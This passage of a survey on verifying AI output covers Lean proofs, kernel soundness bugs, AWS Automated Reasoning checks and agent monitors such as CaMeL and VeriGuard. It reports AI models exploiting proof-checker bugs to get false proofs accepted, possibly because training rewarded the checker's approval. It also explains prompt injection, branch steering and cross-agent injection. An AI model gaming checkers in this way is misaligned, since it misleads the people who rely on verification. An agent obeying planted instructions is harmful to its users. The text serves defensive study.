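The program and the proof may also be in different languages. A model can read TypeScript code and write a Lean version of it, but a proof about the Lean version covers the original only if the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The formal model passed every check but mostly reproduced the appendix of the paper that Etcd's method is based on, and had little connection to Etcd's actual code. Formal models of this kind written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the real code. Running the program and its formal model on the same random inputs catches some differences, and the equivalence checks used for translated code can sometimes prove that there are none.

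### lean-zip and the code beneath it

Writing the program itself in Lean avoids this gap. Ten AI agents working without supervision wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

This specification is also incomplete on its own, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other proofs in lean-zip cover the compression format and the checksums that detect damaged data.

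The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The post's author gave Claude the code without its theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn about the proofs and give up early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs. They ran lean-zip more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

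Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. A tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for basic tasks such as reserving memory. Given an extreme size, the runtime could reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that point.

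The compression theorem remained true. It describes the program as Lean's logic defines it and assumes that the runtime carries out that definition correctly. As the post notes, Csmith's tests of CompCert had a similar outcome.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because it can let the kernel accept a false theorem. Logicians call this a soundness bug. Lean has a statement named False that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of False can get it to accept a proof of anything, including that a faulty program is correct.

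Lean's developers fixed one such bug on 22 July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", and it passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

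The proof relied on a different bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the problem, which became issue 14576. The kernel failed to check part of certain complicated type definitions, so it could accept a definition that made no sense. A fix was ready an hour after the report, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

Accounts of nanoda's role differ. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, cites the case as evidence that rechecking a proof with an independent program was not enough to catch the bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says only that nanoda somehow missed the error too. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that nanoda does not have the bug.

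The false proof used two unrelated bugs, which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes in a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a flaw in how it checked one kind of expression, and the nonsensical part of the false proof happened to be of that kind. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and a fix had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof therefore passed an old version of nanoda, but an up-to-date version would have caught it.

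Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

Neither of the July bugs was likely to affect an honest proof. Lean normally checks definitions before they reach the kernel, and these checks would have caught the problem in the Collatz proof. Bypassing them requires a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and passes definitions directly to the kernel. People rarely do this by mistake, but a language model may do it without intending to deceive if its training rewarded it whenever a checker accepted its proof. Brossard reports de Moura's comment that such cases are "going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting kernel bugs.

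### Several checkers instead of one

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs to be accepted, but that users need current versions of both. A kernel is small compared with the rest of a proof assistant, so one person can write a new kernel from scratch. The organisation that develops Lean has promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

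The benefit depends on how independent the checkers are. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its code for these type definitions is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Breitner (2026) counted five checkers on the site in February 2026 and considered three of them serious, complete kernels: the official one, lean4lean and nanoda.

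More bugs soon tested this approach. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published on 21 August, lists several more fixes to the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of the bugs after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have. A third bug was in Lean's runtime, like the one that Claude found with lean-zip. Lean's kernel runs on this runtime, so a memory error there could make the kernel accept a proof of False. Nanoda doesn't use the runtime and was not affected.

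Nanoda therefore missed a false proof that lean4lean would probably have caught, while lean4lean had a bug that nanoda did not. Using both is safer than using either alone, but a model that searches for false proofs can test them against every public checker. The problem also affects Rocq, the proof assistant in which Leroy wrote the proof of CompCert. In 2026, Claude helped find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

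Lean's developers recommend Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, for checking proofs from a source that might be dishonest. The user supplies one file with the theorem to prove, and the model supplies another with its proof. Comparator processes the model's file in a sandbox, which keeps the file from interfering with the rest of the computer. It then writes the proof to a neutral format and has the kernel check it separately, so a metaprogram in the proof can't tamper with the kernel. According to an earlier description on Ecosyste.ms, the user also lists which axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) the proof may use.

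Comparator would have prevented anyone from exploiting the bug that Hulin found, because the exploit required a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Comparator alone would not have stopped the Collatz proof, because the faulty definition survived the conversion and the kernel then accepted it. The Lean Language Reference notes that bugs of this kind affect Comparator unless users add nanoda as a second checker.

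### What to check before trusting AI-written Lean

A proof checker can confirm only that the proof establishes the theorem in the file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, lists questions to answer before trusting AI-written proofs, starting with whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

The post's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let a, b and c be natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would come to light when no proof of the statement passed the kernel. If a statement is too weak, however, a proof of it can pass, and the mistake can go unnoticed.

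A Lean expert can spot this error in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated Lean. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The same difficulty would arise with a large program, whose specification also depends on many definitions.

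The next check in Xena is whether the code compiles. After Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a first attempt to compile its 13 million lines ran out of memory. The proof then compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code ran in a sandbox because compiling AI-written Lean also runs any metaprograms it contains.

Users should also check which axioms a proof relies on. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Trail of Bits describes a false proof only a few lines long that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited Lean's ability to establish some facts by running compiled code instead of checking each step in the kernel, not a bug in the kernel itself. The compiled version of one text function gave a different answer from its definition, and this contradiction made any statement provable.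 Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms showed an extra axiom for trusting the compiler. The Collatz proof would have passed this check, since its list contained no unusual axioms.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why these checks matter even when nobody tries to cheat. Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining proofs to fail, but in mid-November many of them had not yet gone through all the checks.

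## Checking answers in ordinary language against formal rules

Many companies use language models to answer questions about their own rules, such as whether an employee can take parental leave. The answers are in ordinary English, which a proof checker can't read, but the rules are often precise enough to write in logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that compares the answers with the rules. It is part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models. Language models translate both the rules and the answer into logic, a step known as autoformalisation, and a solver then compares the two.

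Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AWS, describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The results below come from a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues.

### From a policy document to a verdict

The customer first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. A language model goes through it passage by passage and turns it into variables and rules. The software then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example with three variables: isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave. The rule is:

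If isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave.

A person can then optionally review the result. The software displays the rules in simple "if … then" English and warns about contradictory rules and unused variables. It also generates test cases from the rules, and the reviewer can add question-and-answer pairs, each with its expected verdict.

When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim. By default, the software makes three translations and accepts one only if all three agree in meaning. Otherwise it reports that the translation is ambiguous.

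Finally, the solver compares the claim with the rules and premises:

- **Impossible:** the premises contradict the rules.
- **Valid:** the claim is true in every case that satisfies the rules and premises.
- **Invalid:** the claim is false in every such case.
- **Satisfiable:** the claim is true in some of these cases and false in others.

The solver has to test for "impossible" first. If the premises are contradictory, no case satisfies them, so any claim is vacuously true and every answer would count as valid.

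The service returns the verdict with the rules it is based on, or with example cases if the claim is only satisfiable. It does not block answers. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

### A leave question, translated well and badly

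Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver searches for a case in which the rule and the premises hold but the claim is false. No such case exists, because 18 is more than 12, so the answer is valid.

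If the employee has worked there for only 8 months, the same answer is wrong, but the verdict is "satisfiable" because the rule covers when employees are eligible, not when they are ineligible. To get a verdict of "invalid", the reviewer has to add a second rule that full-time employees who have worked there for 12 months or less are not eligible.

Now suppose an employee with two years of service asks, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a translation error that turns "2 years" into tenureMonths = 2 instead of 24. From that wrong number, the solver correctly derives under the second rule that the employee is not eligible, so the check returns "valid" for the chatbot's wrong answer.

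If only one of the three translations contained the error, they would disagree and the software would flag the answer. But all three rely on the same description of the variable, so if it says only "How long the employee has worked", they can all make the same mistake. AWS recommends adding an instruction to convert years to months.

A wrong answer can also pass because of a mistake in the rules. If the handbook's translation omitted the length-of-service condition, every full-time employee would be eligible, and the wrong answer to the employee with 8 months of service would be valid. Parts of the text that match no variable are not checked. In AWS's example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. The check also takes the user's facts as given, so it can pass an answer that is wrong for an employee who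 lied about their length of service.

The solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give an example in which a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. With the usual senior discount, the visit costs $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found that if the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9, the discount is smaller but the total cost falls to about $35.34. It therefore returned "satisfiable", with this purchase as a counterexample.

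### What "up to 99 percent" measures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. When the service became generally available, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) did not define "verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS was still using the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

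The longer wording suggests that the check recognises up to 99 of every 100 correct answers. An and colleagues' figure of more than 99 percent measures something else, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

A sound verifier in the usual sense never approves a wrong answer, but this measure allows some. A check that approves nothing scores 100 percent, so An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers approved. The score also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If 1 percent of its answers are wrong, a check that approves everything scores 99 percent.

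An and colleagues tested their system on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents in which many answers are correct only under certain conditions. They created faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the check should not approve. They ran all 563 through the check three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had reviewed. The table compares their system with language models that judged the answers directly.

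| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 (14.9 percent) | 10 | 99.4 percent |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 (28.0 percent) | 27 | 98.4 percent |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 (32.4 percent) | 30 | 98.2 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 (55.0 percent) | 49 | 97.1 percent |

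To reach 99.4 percent soundness, the system rejected 85 percent of the correct answers (962). Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. The only other system in the test to exceed 99 percent soundness was LINC, an earlier research system, which approved 75 correct answers and one faulty one.

Someone who receives an approved answer mainly needs to know how often approvals are wrong. For Automated Reasoning checks, 10 of 179 approvals were wrong, or 5.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking was wrong in 7.3 percent of its approvals, but it approved almost four times as many correct answers. The difference in error rates is uncertain because the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four different answers. By this measure, the solver offers little advantage over a good judge. Its clearer advantage is that it gives the premises and rules behind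 each verdict, which an auditor can check.

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval is far worse for a bank or hospital than a wrong rejection. A rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot with the solver's feedback. Three rounds of revision with this feedback raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 percent on reviewed policies from six businesses, but ten rounds raised it only from 10.5 to 23.6 percent on ConditionalQA.

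Human review of the rules also helped. On Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the number of faulty answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 faulty answers, a check that wrongly approved 15 percent of such answers would still have about a 5 percent chance of approving none. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

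The service takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificially altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models actually make.

### What the solver cannot settle

A valid answer is guaranteed to follow from the policy if the rules state the policy correctly and the premises and claim correctly state what the exchange means. The solver does not establish either condition, which is why *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting wrong translations, calls this type of guarantee "powerful but conditional".

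Requiring translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but agreement does not prove that the translations are right. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They treat equivalence as evidence of a faithful translation. This test could miss the error in the leave example. If "2 years" becomes tenureMonths = 2 and then "two months" in English, the second logical version will contain the same wrong number as the first.

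### Contracts that check and retry

Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer retries a model call when a check fails. The programmer defines a data structure for the model to fill in and writes the conditions as ordinary code, so the layer needs no solver. For the leave question, the structure could have one field for months of service and another for eligibility, with a condition that eligibility must be false at 12 months or less. A model that enters 2 in the months field for "2 years" and answers no would still pass. On a retry, the layer also lets the model repair a field with a default value, which can satisfy a condition without being true.

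The layer proves nothing in advance, and Leoveanu-Condrei calls contract satisfaction probabilistic. Leoveanu-Condrei estimates how often an output meets every condition by sorting the conditions into groups and multiplying the groups' pass rates as if they were independent. For two groups that each pass 90 percent of the time, this gives 81 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 80 percent, if the groups never fail together, to 90 percent, if they always do.

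### Lean certificates for the steps around a model

The framework in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to prove facts about the calculations that other software performs on the model's output, not about the model itself.

One type of certificate applies to answers based on retrieved documents. Models split the answer into separate claims and label each one as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, both or neither. In Koomullil's example, a medical system recommends a drug with a support score of 95 percent. The score measures only support, so it doesn't show that the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. The Lean theorem guarantees that the software blocks an answer if its contradicted claims make up more than a set share of the total weight. A second procedure can then return the largest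 part of the answer that passes.

The theorem assumes that the models split the answer and labelled the claims correctly. Koomullil declares such assumptions as named axioms in Lean, so users can list the ones a certificate depends on. Five of them concern models, human judgment or data and will always be assumptions. Others are placeholders for mathematics that the Lean code does not yet prove. Of the 46 statements that Koomullil checked this way, 17 depend on no axioms.

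In a test on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of answers. A method based on text similarity could catch them all only by wrongly blocking 26.6 percent. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses after earlier versions of the test, which makes this result less convincing than a success on the first attempt.

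Another certificate concerns document search. Search software often represents a text as a list of numbers called an embedding and looks for documents with similar embeddings, so rewording a question can change which documents it finds. The certificate limits how far the embedding moves across a fixed list of paraphrases, but the proof does not cover paraphrases outside that list. It also tests whether changes of meaning move the embedding further than paraphrases do, which was true for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short queries chosen to be difficult.

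Koomullil also combines the limits for several processing stages into one formula:

B = the smallest value of mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁) over all stages i

Here mᵢ is the largest change that stage i can tolerate, and g is the factor by which each earlier stage can magnify a change. Suppose the first stage tolerates a change of 0.3 and can double any change, and the second tolerates 0.1. The whole system then tolerates 0.05, because a larger change could exceed 0.1 by the time it reaches the second stage. The Lean code proves the result for two stages, while the version for longer chains is only a specification so far.

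Another type of certificate covers agents' actions. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that AWS has also begun to check these actions with automated reasoning.

For the employee with two years of service, a Lean certificate could prove that tenureMonths = 2 rules out parental leave. It would list as an assumption that "2 years" was translated correctly. An auditor could then see that the translation needs checking, but the wrong answer would still have a valid certificate.

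### Avoiding the translation

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a method they call proof-carrying output, which restricts the input to multiple-choice selections and signed documents. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can check. Given an input x, the AI system returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that the answer complies with the rule. For parental leave, x could be a signed employment record with a start date and y could be yes or no, so no model would have to interpret the phrase "2 years".

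Independent software checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. The commitment covers the question, rule, answer, proof, software version and time. The proof stays hidden until an audit, when the ledger shows whether anyone has changed the proof. Avni and colleagues implemented the method for tax calculations, self-driving cars and explanations of recommendations.

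The proof assumes that the published rule is right and the input is authentic. The method also does not cover free-form prose, so a chatbot that discusses leave with employees in ordinary language would still need autoformalisation.

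## Checking an agent's actions before they run

A runtime monitor has to block an agent's forbidden actions before they happen, because the agent acts on its own output and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A wrong answer about parental leave, by contrast, does no harm until someone relies on it.

Much of the work on monitors for agents addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the planted text together and may follow either. Training can make a model more resistant, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences based on learned behaviour generally give no hard guarantee.

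### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of such monitors is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done on other inputs.

This limits the policies a checker can enforce. It must judge each run on its own. Every violation must show within a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo it. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each one rules out some definite bad event.

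"Never send this file outside the company" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of sending. "The task is eventually done well" is not a safety property, because an unfinished task might still be finished later, so a monitor can't identify a step that breaks the rule. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce somewhat more than those that can only stop a program.

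A monitor can be a small automaton, like the ones that enforce grammars. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

Blocking an action never violates a safety property, so a monitor that blocks everything satisfies every such property. Evaluations of monitors therefore also count how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

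Secrecy is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals someone's salary depends on what the message would have been in another run with a different salary. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file. Information-flow tracking is a less drastic method that labels each value with its origin and copies the label to everything computed from that value. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents an agent called Fides, concludes that such labels can enforce secrecy for explicit flows, in which the secret or something computed from it is passed on directly.

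### One request, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines these labels with a monitor. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but no untrusted text. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text but has no access to tools. The interpreter is the program that carries out the plan.

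Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. The planner writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it could look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("Anna")
address = ask_reader("Find the address in this email", email)
report = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(address, report)
```

The interpreter then runs the plan:

1. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
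2. It gives the text to the reader, which must return a value in the form of an email address. The address inherits the "untrusted" label.
3. It fetches the report, whose label lists who may read it, for example the user's colleagues.
4. Before sending, it passes the address, the report and their labels to the policy for the email tool. The policy is a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

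A sensible policy allows the call only if the recipient may read the report. If Anna is a colleague, the report goes out.

Suppose the email also contains a planted instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never receives the instruction, and the plan has no step that forwards the inbox. At worst, the instruction makes the reader return the stranger's address instead of Anna's. The policy then blocks the outgoing email because the stranger is not allowed to read the report.

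A stricter policy would also block the honest request. Nikolaou and colleagues require the recipient of a direct message to come from a trusted source. In their example, a plan takes Bob's address from a channel's messages and sends him the time of a meeting. The rule rejects the plan even if the address is right, and it would also stop the report from reaching Anna. The policy based on permitted readers avoids this, but the user would still have to give a new customer access to the report before sending it.

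### The guarantee and its price

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent makes only the tool calls in a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new branch. Second, every tool call must satisfy the policy. Neither part depends on how well the models resist planted instructions.

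CaMeL's trusted base includes the interpreter, the labels and the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers left its formal treatment to future work, so its guarantee comes from its design and has no machine-checked proof like CompCert's.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated chat, banking, travel and office software, and 629 cases in which the agent also faces an attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL on all of them. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent) and 195 of the 629 attacked ones (31 percent). SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59 ordinary tasks and 356 attacked ones, with a low rate of successful attacks. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

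Other evaluations found higher completion rates. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security company SentinelAI, cites 67 percent from an early version of the CaMeL paper. The completion rate seems to depend heavily on the planner. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably reduce these failures, but it would help less with another 17 tasks, in which the policies blocked the plan even though there was no attack.

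CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, the largest increase of any defence compared.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the user to paste a harmful request. Tallam and Miller add that the agent's final answer can repeat planted text, and a person may then act on it. Information can also leak without any labelled value reaching a tool. An observer might learn something about a secret from how often a loop runs, whether an error occurs or how long a step takes.

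Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to them. The planner can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover many situations in advance. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models without this protection.

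An attacker still can't add actions to such a plan, but can make a page look as if a particular branch applies, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A policy does little to stop it, because the same click can close a window or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tested cross-checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what the first one found, and describe all such defences as probabilistic.

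The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. If one agent passes a task to another, text that the first agent labelled untrusted can become part of the second agent's request, which the second agent trusts. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which text planted in a database added an action to another agent's plan. Each agent checks only its own run, and the label is lost when text passes between agents, so it doesn't help that Schneider had shown that several monitors watching one program together enforce all their policies.

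They solve this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. The change reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

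Because CaMeL's plan is a program, a verifier can examine every path through it before the agent acts. Schneider's limit doesn't apply here because it concerns monitors that observe only the steps taken so far. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules about entire runs with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through those states.

In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent that handles security alerts must eventually resolve any incident ticket it opens or escalate it to a specialist team. A runtime monitor can't determine at any given step that a ticket will stay open forever. The model checker can detect that a plan ends with the ticket still open, and it then produces a counterexample that the planner uses to repair the plan.

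To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues took a safe plan and broke it in seven ways, such as leaving out the approval needed before disconnecting a computer. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap reflects a difference in what the two systems can check and doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

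Some rules still need a runtime monitor. CaMeLoT could fully express only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, because the others depend on facts such as who can read a shared file at the moment of sending. It also approximates loops, which can make it reject safe plans. It can confirm that a plan calls the tool that resolves a ticket, but not that the agent has dealt with the incident properly.

### Rules written by hand

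*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets a developer add rules to an existing agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a bank transfer (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

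Wang and colleagues tested it in three areas:

- **Code:** an agent received 750 risky programming instructions from 25 categories. The rules caught over 90 percent of the unsafe programs it tried to run.
- **Household robots:** without rules, a simulated robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With rules, it carried out none in any of ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.
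- **Driving:** with rules from an earlier project, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken it.

Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run of the code agent took 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues based the rules for code and robots on descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well rules work against risks that someone has foreseen.

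The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from examples. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robot, about 96 percent of the alarms were justified, but the rules missed 29 percent of the dangerous cases. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

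### A proof about the policy

AgentSpec includes no proof that a rule does what its author intended. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof before the agent runs. A user writes a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns the request into a Python function, which allows or denies an action, and a contract for it. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading itself, and then tests the function. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. Once the agent is running, the function checks every action.

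Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection and attacks on an agent's memory. They compared it with a language model that judged directly whether each action complied with the request. Both reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. The table gives average percentages.

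| Model | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack, model as judge | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

The proof probably contributed little to these scores. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof matters for inputs outside the benchmark, because it covers every input that satisfies the function's precondition.

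The verification does not cover how the function gets its inputs, which a language model fills in from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, the text gives one recipient's address but identifies the other only by name, as "Dona Jhonson". The expected result still lists the address dona@example.com. If Dona's real address were outside the company, the function could correctly approve an address that the model had made up.

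### Who writes the policy, and what false alarms cost

Developers have to write the policies for CaMeL and AgentSpec, and a large organisation may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller warn that this leads to duplicated and inconsistent rules. VeriGuard has a model write the policies instead, but Miculicich and colleagues say that users must still check that the contract expresses what they want.

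A sound check can still let an unsafe action through if the policy lacks a rule against it. Koomullil's framework also includes Lean proofs that an agent's action satisfies its precondition. In Koomullil's test with files in a sandbox, this check blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions inserted into the agent's work, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden text patterns. The proof check blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. Koomullil had aimed to block 95 percent of the unsafe actions, but according to the logs, the check missed some because the policy lacked the necessary conditions.

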